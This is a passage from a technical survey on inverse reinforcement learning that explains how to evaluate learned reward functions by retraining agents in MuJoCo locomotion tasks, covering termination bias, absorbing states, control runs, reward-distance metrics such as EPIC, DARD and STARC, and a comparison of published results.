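$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The new agent could be trained on $g$, $f$ or the discriminator's full logit, $f - \log \pi$. The logit is the wrong choice because it still contains the old policy's probabilities. $g$ and $f$ differ only in the $h$ terms, which are potential-based shaping, so choosing between them affects only how fast a new agent learns, as long as the code sets $h$ to zero after a fall. In the original environment, $f$ seems better because near the optimum it approximates the expert's log-probabilities, which penalise each mistake immediately.

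The $\log \pi$ term can also cause problems earlier, during joint training. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. They found that the term significantly hurts joint training, mainly because it works badly with SAC. An AIRL reward learned with SAC may therefore already be poor by the time it is frozen. Ni and colleagues paired AIRL with SAC and, despite a great deal of tuning, could not get it to work outside HalfCheetah.

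GAIL's discriminator has no policy term. The basic test should use the same reward formula the joint policy trained on, because switching between $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative, would change the reward's sign.

Many implementations rescale each input to the reward network to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using statistics that they update as the policy collects data. If those updates continue during retraining, the new agent's early falls shift the statistics, and the same state earns different rewards at different times. The experimenter therefore has to freeze the statistics as well as the network's weights. Orsini and colleagues found that input normalisation often affects performance more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm. The experimenter also has to switch off any dropout (random silencing of units) in the reward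 network.

Some methods have no single network to freeze. In Diwan and colleagues' method, the joint policy learns from a fitted reward network combined with the most recent discriminators, typically 80 to 120 of them. Freezing only the fitted network would give a new agent a slightly different reward from the one the joint policy was trained on.

### Setting the scale

Reinforcement learning code usually works best when rewards are neither huge nor tiny. A safe way to rescale them is to compute the standard deviation of the frozen reward once, on a fixed batch of recorded steps, and divide every reward by it. The temperature must be divided by the same number, or the best policy changes.

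Subtracting the mean is riskier because it changes how much the agent gains by keeping an episode going. Suppose a learned reward gives Hopper 3 per step for standing still and 5 for hopping. If the mean is 4, subtracting it leaves −1 per step for standing. An agent that has learned to stand but not yet to hop then gets a higher return by falling over, which ends the episode.

In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) normalise the learned reward by a running mean and standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, the only harm from subtracting the mean is that it rises as the agent improves, so the same behaviour earns less reward. On Hopper, subtracting the mean also changes the incentive to stay upright. For Atari games, they pass the reward through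 a sigmoid, which maps every value to between 0 and 1. This makes every step's reward positive and shrinks the differences between high rewards, so it can change which policy is best.

Ni and colleagues instead clamp the reward network's output between −10 and 10. They apply the clamp during reward learning, so it is part of the learned function and should stay on during retraining. It also limits the harm from large errors in unfamiliar states. When using several reward networks, McKinney and colleagues normalise each network's output before averaging, so that no network dominates just because its outputs are larger.

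### Choosing the algorithm and temperature

The first retraining run should use the same algorithm that trained the joint policy, so that a change of algorithm can't explain a failure. McKinney and colleagues trained both policies with SAC, and Diwan and colleagues used PPO for both. A second run with a different algorithm tests the stronger claim that the reward is reusable.

The temperature should match the one assumed in reward learning, because even a perfect reward produces the wrong action probabilities at another temperature, as with the 70/30 expert. Ni and colleagues trained their experts at temperature 0.2 and used the same value for f-IRL, but set it to 1 for AIRL, whose discriminator assumes 1. For this test, the experimenter should fix SAC's temperature rather than let the algorithm adjust it. PPO's equivalent setting is the weight on the entropy bonus. Diwan and colleagues tuned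 it separately for each environment and found that values between 0.00008 and 0.005 generally worked best.

The discount factor also needs to match. Orsini and colleagues rank it among the most important settings and found that values from 0.97 to 0.99 work well on all their tasks. Across that range, though, the weight of a reward 100 steps away varies widely, from 5% of an immediate reward's at 0.97 to 37% at 0.99.

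### Seeds, steps and stopping

The new agent has to start with random weights in all its networks, no stored experience and no access to the demonstrations. This is easy to get wrong in a codebase built for imitation. f-IRL carries its policy network over between rounds of reward learning, and some imitation methods mix expert transitions into the agent's training data or start from a cloned policy. Any of these would give the new agent information that did not come from the reward.

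The random seed determines the agent's initial weights, so Diwan and colleagues retrain with new seeds. With a seed used during reward learning, the agent could start from the same weights as the joint policy and make many of the same early mistakes, which the reward had adjusted to.

Results vary between learned rewards and between retraining runs on the same reward. McKinney and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by learning ten rewards for each setting and retraining five times on each, for 50 runs per setting. Doing all 50 runs on a single reward would give a precise estimate for that reward but almost no information about the algorithm that produced it.

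How long to train depends on the algorithm. Ni and colleagues trained their SAC experts for 1 million steps on Hopper and 3 million on the other tasks, while Li and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million. A sensible budget is the number of steps the chosen algorithm needs on the true reward, plus a generous margin, because an inferred reward may be harder to learn from.

Training should stop when the return under the *inferred* reward levels off. The experimenter can record the true return during training but shouldn't use it to decide when to stop or which policy to report. The true return sometimes declines while the inferred return is still rising, and reporting the policy with the highest true return would hide that failure.

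### What happens when the robot falls

Of all these choices, the treatment of falls can distort the result most. In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, a fall ends the episode, and standard code then counts all later reward as zero. A constant reward $r$ over $T$ steps has the discounted return

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives:

| Reward on every step | Return if the robot stays up for 1,000 steps | Return if it falls at step 20 |
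|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 18 |
| −1 | −100 | −18 |
| +1, and +1 forever after a fall | 100 | 100 |

As with GAIL's flat reward, an agent learns to balance if the constant is positive and to fall if it is negative. The third row previews one of the remedies below.

An agent can therefore appear fairly competent after training on a reward that carries no information about the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with a GAIL discriminator that they never trained. It output 0.5 for every input, so the reward was constant and positive. The agent trained on this reward reached a true return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed a policy that copied the expert's actions directly. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, and an agent that only balances still collects much of it.

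Orsini and colleagues found the same *survival bias* in a much larger study. In five of their ten tasks, including the four locomotion tasks that end with a fall, longer episodes go with better behaviour. On those five, $-\log(1-D)$ clearly beat the other reward formulas when the code counted all reward after a fall as zero. Its advantage disappeared once they corrected for the bias. Much of its apparent success therefore came from its positive sign rather than from imitation.

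The bias works against the agent in tasks where it should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner takes a detour, going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A perfect discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of data:

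| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

At a discount of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the backward move zero reward, but the detour still earns more because it collects the first reward twice. If the experimenter freezes this reward function, a new agent's best policy is to move back and forth between the two states forever, for a return of about 35.

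Negative rewards instead encourage the agent to end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive and negative rewards on tasks where the episode should end once the agent completes the task. With positive rewards, GAIL ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the tasks. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways, episodes were shorter and the success rate was lower, because the agent went to the nearest state that ended the episode.

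Even with AIRL's ideal reward, $\log \pi_E$, a new agent may learn to fall before it learns to hop. At temperature 1, the expert's policy remains optimal when falls end the episode, because a fall that the expert would avoid requires a heavily penalised departure from that policy. But a beginner departs from the expert's policy on every step. If it loses 0.5 per step on average as a result, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it loses 50 in total by staying up for 1,000 steps, but only 9 by falling at step 20. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a similar effect in joint training. Early on, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so AIRL's rewards are mostly negative and agents often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

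Without the entropy bonus, the sign of $\log \pi_E$ depends on how noisy the expert's actions are, which can differ between experts with the same gait. Suppose the expert draws each of Hopper's three torques from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An agent that always applies the expert's average torques earns $-3\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per step, which is +4.2 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and −0.7 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. With the first expert, the agent earns more by staying up. With the second, it would earn more by falling if a small departure from those torques is enough to cause a fall.

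The 1,000-step time limit needs separate handling, because a robot that reaches it has not failed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that really last a fixed time from tasks where the limit only breaks up the training. Hopper is normally the second kind. If the code treats the limit like a fall, then under a constant reward of +1 a state seems to be worth about 10 at step 990 but 100 at step 10. The policy cannot tell the two cases apart, because none of its 11 inputs gives the time. The usual solution is to add an estimate of the future return when the limit interrupts an episode.

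### Absorbing states and fixed-length episodes

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for what comes after the end. When an episode ends, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and which has its own learned reward $r(s_a)$. The return from the last step $T$ becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discriminator is trained on absorbing states from both the expert's data and the learner's, with an extra input that marks them as absorbing. If Hopper's expert never falls, absorbing states appear only in the learner's data, so their reward becomes low. If the expert reaches a goal and stops, absorbing states appear in the expert's data too, so stopping gets an appropriate reward. A constant reward no longer favours either outcome, as in the third row of the table of returns.

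For retraining, the experimenter has to freeze $r(s_a)$ along with the rest of the reward and apply it whenever the new agent falls. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula multiplies $r(s_a)$ by 99, so an error of 0.1 changes the value of a fall by about 10. This sensitivity may be why Kostrikov and colleagues found the formula much less stable than letting the agent learn the value of the absorbing state step by step. Diwan and colleagues do use the formula, both for their own method and for the adversarial methods they compare it with.

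If the joint policy has stopped falling by the end of reward learning, fresh data contain no absorbing states, and $r(s_a)$ can become inaccurate. This is a problem for retraining because a new agent will fall in nearly all of its early episodes. Keeping data from earlier falls in the discriminator's training set should help.

Absorbing states also have practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that they turn a finite-length task into an infinite one and require changes to the environment's code.

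A more thorough remedy is to remove early endings altogether, so that a fallen Hopper lies on the floor until step 1,000. Episodes of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations, according to *imitation* (2022), a paper on an open-source library of imitation and reward learning algorithms. According to the library's documentation, absorbing states don't fully solve the problem, because the hand-designed rule that ends an episode contains a good deal of information about the task. In the simple benchmark CartPole, where an episode ends when a pole tips over, an algorithm only has to learn "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Absorbing states only let all algorithms exploit that information equally.

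The library therefore raises an error by default if a user trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. The companion package seals provides fixed-length versions of many MuJoCo tasks. Under the documentation's guidelines, researchers can make exceptions, for example when the rule for ending an episode is trivial and the behaviour is complex, but they should still disclose the rule prominently. A robot that must not fall over while it solves a Rubik's cube would fit this exception.

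Fixed-length episodes make the test harder because the frozen reward has to rank states the expert may never have visited, such as lying on the floor. They are still the better choice for judging what the reward has learned, but absorbing states make more sense for comparing with published results on the standard tasks.

Before training any robots, an experimenter can check the code on two tiny tasks from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm that succeeds on one and fails on the other probably has a termination bias.

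### Control runs

The true return of a retrained policy means little without something to compare it with. Four further results make it interpretable.

A control run trains the same algorithm on the true reward, for the same number of steps and with the same treatment of falls. If this agent also falls short of the expert, the algorithm or the budget is at least partly responsible, and the inferred reward may be fine. For example, PPO reached 2,212 on Hopper in the table of benchmark tasks above, while the SAC expert of Ni and colleagues scored 3,593. Retraining with that PPO set-up would therefore reach about 62% of that expert's score even with a perfect reward.

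A constant-reward control replaces the frozen reward with its average value and leaves the rest of the set-up unchanged. It shows how much of the score comes from the reward's sign and the rule for ending episodes. A random policy is not a sufficient baseline, because an agent trained on a constant reward can score well above it. Diwan and colleagues list Hopper returns of 25 for a random policy and 3,532 for their expert. On that scale, the constant-reward agent of Kostrikov and colleagues would be 28% of the way from random to expert. If episodes have a fixed length, every policy earns the same return under a constant reward, so the control should do no better than random behaviour.

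Reward learning already produces the joint policy's score, so no extra training is needed to get it. If the joint policy is also poor, the algorithm never learned the task, and retraining adds little information. If the joint policy is good but the retrained policy is poor, the reward worked only alongside the policy it was trained with.

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning that predicts the expert's action from the state, without a reward. If a clone does as well as the retrained policy, the inferred reward added nothing to the demonstrations in this environment. The clone must learn from the same data as the IRL algorithm. Kostrikov and colleagues keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration, as Ho and Ermon did, because cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has complete trajectories.

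### How published protocols differ

Researchers have made these choices in quite different ways:

| Study | Tasks | Treatment of the reward | Algorithm | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | Clamped between −10 and 10 | SAC, temperature 0.2 (1 for AIRL) | 3 seeds |
| McKinney and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Frozen network of state, action and next state | SAC | 10 rewards, 5 retraining runs on each |
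| Li and colleagues | Hopper, HalfCheetah | Running normalisation, plus a penalty on large torques | PPO, 10 million steps | 3 seeds |
| *BiCQL-ML* | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | Fixed network of state and action | SAC | 42 seeds |
| Diwan and colleagues | Point Maze, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper | Learned reward for absorbing states | PPO | New seeds |

Li and colleagues add a torque penalty that is part of the benchmark's own reward, with the same default weight. Their agents therefore learn from the inferred reward and part of the true one. A run on the penalty alone would show how much that part contributes. *BiCQL-ML* assumes an expert at temperature 1 but doesn't report the temperature of its SAC runs or how it handles falls, so its Hopper, Walker2d and Ant scores are harder to interpret than its HalfCheetah scores.

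McKinney and colleagues have the cleanest design for testing whether a reward can train a new agent, because they repeat both stages and HalfCheetah has no falls to confuse the result. But a single task in which the robot cannot fail early is a narrow test. Diwan and colleagues cover more tasks and take the most care over falls. Any study that includes Hopper could easily add a constant-reward run, which would show how much of the score comes from balancing alone.

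## Measuring how closely the policy matches the expert

The experimenter runs the retrained policy and the expert in the simulator, and can check both whether the policy's return under the true reward is as high as the expert's and whether the policy behaves like the expert. Researchers often compare only the returns and then describe the policy as matching the expert, even though policies with equal returns can behave very differently.

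In Hopper, a policy can match the expert's score exactly and still fall over in every episode. Ignoring the small penalty for torques, the reward at each step is the robot's speed plus a bonus for staying upright, set here at 1. An expert that moves at speed 2 for all 1,000 steps scores 3,000. A policy that moves at speed 4 and falls at step 600 also scores 3,000.

### Return ratio and normalised return

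The simplest score is the *return ratio*, the policy's average return under the true reward divided by the expert's. The *normalised return* also subtracts the return of a policy $\pi_0$ that acts at random:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{J(\pi)}{J(\pi_E)}, \qquad \text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Normalised return rescales returns so that a random policy has 0 and the expert has 1. On Ant, Fu and colleagues report returns of 1,238.6 for AIRL's joint policy, 1,537.9 for the expert and −108.1 for random actions. The ratio of AIRL's return to the expert's is 1,238.6 / 1,537.9 = 0.81, and AIRL's normalised return is 1,346.7 / 1,646.0 = 0.82.

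The ratio and the normalised return are close for the ant because a random ant scores near zero. They differ greatly on Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright and every return is negative. The expert scores −179.6, AIRL −204.7 and random actions −654.5. AIRL's ratio is therefore 1.14, which makes it look better than the expert although it is worse, and random actions have a ratio of 3.64. AIRL's normalised return is 0.95, which correctly places it slightly below the expert.

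But normalising makes the result depend on the baseline. For HalfCheetah, the same table gives the random policy a return of 988.4, which is probably missing a minus sign, since a robot moving at random makes little forward progress. AIRL with a state-only reward scored 891.9 on this task. Its normalised return is −0.12 with the printed baseline and 0.67 with the minus sign restored. Printing the raw returns next to any ratio would help readers catch such errors.

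Two normalised returns can also measure different things. Orsini and colleagues evaluate each policy ten times during training and average the results, so learning quickly raises the score. A policy that eventually matches the expert could score only 0.8 on their scale because it learned slowly.

### Why ratios from different papers do not compare

These are three results on HalfCheetah:

| Policy | Return | Expert's return | Ratio |
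|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, joint policy, from Fu and colleagues | 1,840 | 1,811 | 1.02 |
| AIRL, joint policy, from Ni and colleagues | 2,367 | 12,427 | 0.19 |
| f-IRL, retrained policy, from Ni and colleagues | about 12,700 | 12,427 | 1.02 |

The first and last rows have the same ratio, but the return in the last row is about seven times higher. Fu and colleagues trained their expert with TRPO, while Ni and colleagues used SAC. Measured against the SAC expert, the AIRL policy in the first row would have a ratio of 0.15. The AIRL policy in the second row earned a higher return than the one in the first, but its ratio is low enough to suggest that it failed.

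A ratio measures how well an algorithm reproduced its own expert's score, so both results of 1.02 are successes by that standard. They don't show that the two algorithms are equally good, because a slow run may be much easier to reproduce than a fast one. The first result also comes from a joint policy, so it isn't evidence about retraining. Even the raw returns are comparable only if both teams used the same version of the environment.

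A ratio of 1.02 is also no closer a match than 0.98. The excess over 1 is probably noise here, because the returns of the SAC expert's own HalfCheetah trajectories have a standard deviation of 486, about 4% of their mean.

### Noise, seeds and spread

The experimenter can score a trained policy by letting it draw its actions at random, as in training, or by having it always take the central action, which removes the noise. Orsini and colleagues found that removing the noise improves scores. Ni and colleagues keep it for both the learner and the expert. Either choice is fine for comparing returns if the learner and the expert get the same treatment. Otherwise, a noise-free learner can outscore a noisy expert even when the two are the same network.

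Comparisons of behaviour should keep the randomness in how the expert and the retrained policy choose actions. Suppose the expert picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the retrained policy picks A 55% of the time and B 45%. Without the randomness, both would pick A every time and appear identical.

Running more episodes gives a more precise score for one trained policy, but measuring how often retraining works requires more seeds. Ni and colleagues used three, Fu and colleagues used five, and *Hybrid-AIRL*, a study described below, used ten.

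Three seeds are too few when some runs fail outright. Ni and colleagues report that maximum-entropy IRL, given one Ant demonstration, produced joint policies with a mean return of 3,179 and a standard deviation of 2,721. Two runs near 4,750 and one near 40 would give these figures, and in that case no run had a return close to the mean. If retraining fails one time in five, there is a 51% chance that all three seeds succeed and the failures go unnoticed. With ten seeds, that chance drops to 11%.

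The *interquartile mean* limits the influence of extreme runs by discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. If eight of ten retrained policies have a normalised return of 0.95 and two have 0, the ordinary mean is 0.76 and the interquartile mean is 0.95. The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, but it leaves out the failures, which matter a great deal for judging whether a reward is reliable. It makes sense to report it together with the share of runs below some threshold, such as 0.5, or to plot every run.

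A *bootstrap* estimates error bars by measuring how much a statistic varies across many random resamples of the runs. When a study does several retraining runs on each inferred reward, as McKinney and colleagues did, the scores are not independent, because one bad reward can make all its runs fail. The bootstrap should therefore resample the rewards and keep all the runs for each one together.

### Measuring behaviour

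The most complete comparison is between occupancy measures. In practice researchers often compare only the states, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \int \rho_E(s) \log \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\, ds.$$

This *forward* divergence is large if the expert often visits states that the learner rarely reaches. Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse* divergence, which is large if the learner often visits states that the expert rarely reaches. For example, a Hopper that copies half of the expert's stride and then stands still would have a high forward divergence, while one that hops properly but sometimes falls would have a high reverse divergence.

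Ni and colleagues estimated both measures for joint policies on Reacher, the simulated arm. They compared 10,000 samples from a target distribution with 30,000 states from the learner, and used the distance from each sample to its third-nearest neighbour to estimate the density there. This works well for the fingertip's position, which has two dimensions, but is much harder for Hopper's 11 dimensions, because samples in high dimensions are all far apart.

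The experimenter can also train a fresh classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the retrained policy's and test it on new data. If the two occupancy measures are identical, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. For a 70/30 expert and an 80/20 learner, the best possible accuracy is 55%. A weak classifier would also score near 50%, so the experimenter should check that it can detect a known difference, such as that between the expert and a slightly perturbed copy.

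*Action agreement* is easier to compute. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) define it as the percentage of visited states in which the learner picks the same action as the expert. They needed it for poker, where a high return was weak evidence that the learner played like the expert. Their agents trained against an opponent that played at random, and even a player who always raises can expect to win money that way.

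When the expert acts randomly, measuring how often a policy's actions agree with the expert's can rank a worse policy above a perfect copy. If the expert picks action A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a perfect copy choosing independently agrees with it only 58% of the time, while a policy that always picks A agrees 70% of the time. Comparing the action probabilities avoids this problem. It also works for continuous actions such as torques, which almost never match exactly.

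Measured agreement also depends on which states are used for the comparison. A learner can match the expert almost perfectly on the states the expert visited and still drift away from them when it acts on its own. Testing on the states the learner visits reveals this drift, but it requires an expert that can be queried for its action in those states. This is possible in benchmarks, where the expert is a network, but usually not with a set of human recordings.

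Silue and colleagues measured agreement with the expert during joint training but judged their retrained agents by return alone. They warn that the setting with the best joint policy may not produce the best reward for retraining, so a behavioural score for the joint policy cannot replace one for the retrained policy.

Finally, one can compare the policy's gait with the expert's. Fu and colleagues observed that the best policy for their ant runs sideways. Ant's reward depends on forward progress rather than on which way the body faces, so an ant that ran facing forward at the same speed and with the same torques would earn the same return. A video or a plot of the torso's angle would show the difference. Comparing two recordings step by step is less useful, because identical gaits look different when they are half a stride out of phase.

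For locomotion, an easy improvement on reporting only the total return is to report its parts, which are episode length, average speed and torque cost. These would show when a Hopper policy runs twice as fast as the expert but always falls.

### Why a small reward error can mean a large loss

All these measures require retraining a policy, which is slow, and a bad result can come from the learning algorithm rather than the inferred reward. On a benchmark, where the true reward is available, comparing it directly with the inferred reward may seem preferable.

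The average difference between two reward functions' values can be a badly misleading measure of how similar they are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show this with an example in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two functions that are almost equal everywhere but rank all policies in opposite orders. Conversely, a reward and the same reward times 1,000 have very different values but rank all policies identically.

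Even after the scale is fixed, a low test error does not guarantee a good policy, because the test set measures error only on the states it contains and a policy trained on the reward will visit others. Suppose an inferred reward for Hopper is exact except in one crouching posture, where it gives 10 per step instead of 0. If that posture makes up one in 10,000 test states, the average error is 0.001. If good hopping earns 3 per step, an agent trained on this reward that discovers the posture and can hold it will stay there, and its true reward will be zero. The *regret*, meaning the true return lost compared with the best policy, is as large as the full return from hopping.

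### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores differences in scale and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. Shaping disappears because its effects cancel. Raising the potential of state $s$ by 1 lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by 1, and the formula subtracts that average from the reward. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way against the term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$.

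The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways and trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds. In the table, the coverage distribution mixes random and expert behaviour, and the correlations are calculated from the distances.

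| Reward | EPIC distance | Correlation | Joint policy's return | Retrained policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | – | −5.19 |
| Regression on true reward values | 0.03 | 0.999 | – | −5.47 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | 0.99 | – | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | 0.67 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −0.60 | −5.05 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | 0.68 | – | −30.4 |

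EPIC cleanly separates the rewards that can train a policy from those that cannot, while the joint policies' returns do not. But this comparison covers six rewards in two well-separated groups, so it provides little evidence about the cases in between. Distance and regret also moved together across checkpoints saved during reward learning, which is more persuasive.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When coverage comes from the expert alone, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is only 0.00005, because the expert never goes near that spot. Yet policies trained on Mirage fail completely. The distance rises to 0.40 only when the coverage includes some wandering behind the wall.

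They also proved a bound. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the regret of using $\pi_B$ under $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ grows when the coverage distribution under-represents transitions that either policy makes. The bound is very loose. For a true reward that is always +1 or −1, with $K=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.1 allows a regret of at least 160 out of a possible 200.

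### Taking the dynamics into account

EPIC draws $s$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that no robot could make. It does this deliberately because the environment might change, but a reward network has not been trained on such transitions, so its output on them is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance built like EPIC except that it draws the next states from a model of the environment.

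On a version of Reacher, they compared two learned rewards, using random actions for coverage and averaging over five seeds:

| Reward learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on a shaped true reward | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The worse reward is closer to the true reward under EPIC, while DARD orders the two correctly. But a small difference in DARD goes with a very large difference in return. The values also depend on coverage. The regression reward's distance rises from 0.050 to 0.184 when coverage comes from expert behaviour instead of random actions. DARD can rank rewards under one coverage distribution, but there is no set value below which a reward is good enough.

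Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because it then mostly compares noise. Their example is robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, a description that probably fits much of MuJoCo locomotion.

Skalse and colleagues criticise both distances on theoretical grounds. They prove that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. The bound above scales with the size of the reward, but returns can barely differ between policies even when the reward is large at every step. A small distance under STARC, their own family of distances, does guarantee this when states and actions are finite. STARC also treats two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they spread the same average reward over the possible next states.

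That last property matters for AIRL's ideal state-action reward, $\log \pi_E$. If the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1, this reward's STARC distance from the true reward is zero in the original environment. Its EPIC distance generally is not, because EPIC compares rewards across all possible dynamics. So a small EPIC distance, measured with good coverage, is stronger evidence that retraining will work in the original environment than a large one is that it will fail.

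Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. On Reacher, which has continuous states, their STARC estimate ranked five hand-written rewards in the expected order. However, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, when the correct value is zero. The estimated distance to the reversed reward, the worst case, was 1.71.

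None of these distances can replace retraining on a robot yet, and all of them require the true reward. They are most useful for diagnosing failures. If a retrained Hopper performs badly and the distance is small under broad coverage, the experimenter should first suspect the learning algorithm or the training budget. If the distance is large, the reward is the more likely cause.

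## Results in the environment where the demonstrations were made

In the simplest test, the new policy controls the same robot under the same dynamics as the expert. Even here, published results range from policies that match the expert to ones that do no better than random actions. In 2020, Ni and colleagues came close to the expert on most tasks with two methods and failed completely with a third. Later studies by Sapora and colleagues and Diwan and colleagues mostly found large losses in performance. The choice of reward-learning method explains much of this variation, because each study contains both good and bad results. The rest is harder to explain because the studies differ in many other ways.

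The table shows the locomotion results. In cells with an arrow, the joint policy's score comes first and the retrained policy's second. Ni and colleagues report ratios to the expert's return, while Diwan and colleagues report normalised returns. Random policies score so close to zero on these tasks that converting between the two measures changes each figure by at most about 0.06.

| Study and reward-learning method | Policy training | Demonstrations | Seeds | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
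|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, f-IRL | SAC | 1 | 3 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 1.02 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Ni and colleagues, maximum-entropy IRL | SAC | 1 | 3 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.79 |
| Ni and colleagues, AIRL | SAC | 1 | 3 | 0.01, no retraining | 0.00, no retraining | 0.19 → −0.03 | 0.00, no retraining |
| Sapora and colleagues, GAIL-style | PPO | 100 | 5 | Plateau below expert | Plateau below expert | No test | Negative return |
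| Sapora and colleagues, IRL++ | PPO | 100 | 5 | Better than GAIL-style | Better than GAIL-style | No test | Better than GAIL-style |
| Diwan and colleagues, trust region IRL | PPO | 30 | 20 | 0.49 → 0.36 | No test | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.91 → 0.63 |
| Diwan and colleagues, AIRL | PPO | 30 | 20 | 0.68 → 0.12 | No test | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.59 → 0.10 |
| Diwan and colleagues, NEAR | PPO | 30 | 20 | 0.22 | No test | 0.09 | 0.46 |
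| *BiCQL-ML* | SAC | 1 or 10 | 42 | Near-optimal with 10 | Curves only | Near-optimal with 10 | Curves only |

The reported seed counts may not apply to the retrained policies. Ni and colleagues report three seeds for their joint policies but give no separate number for retraining. Diwan and colleagues report 20 seeds for their experiments in general, not for retraining specifically.

### Near-expert results from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL

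Ni and colleagues gave each method a single expert trajectory, picked for its high return, and trained the new SAC agents until they converged. With f-IRL, the new agents earned 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. Each figure averages three versions of f-IRL, one for each divergence described earlier.

Maximum-entropy IRL did about as well, so the success does not depend on f-IRL's particular objective. It more likely comes from something in the design the two methods share. Both used the same kind of reward network and the same SAC settings, and both ran ten SAC episodes between reward updates. Both also follow the gradient of an objective that assumes a soft-optimal policy.

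On Ant, the new policies outperformed the joint ones. The gap is largest for maximum-entropy IRL, whose average rose from 0.54 to 0.79. Its joint scores are consistent with two good runs and one complete failure, in which case the good runs would have averaged about 0.80, almost the same as the new policies. The failed run may have learned a good reward while its policy got stuck, or Ni and colleagues may have retrained only on a reward from a successful run. They do not say which rewards they used, and if they selected them by joint score, their retraining results are somewhat optimistic.

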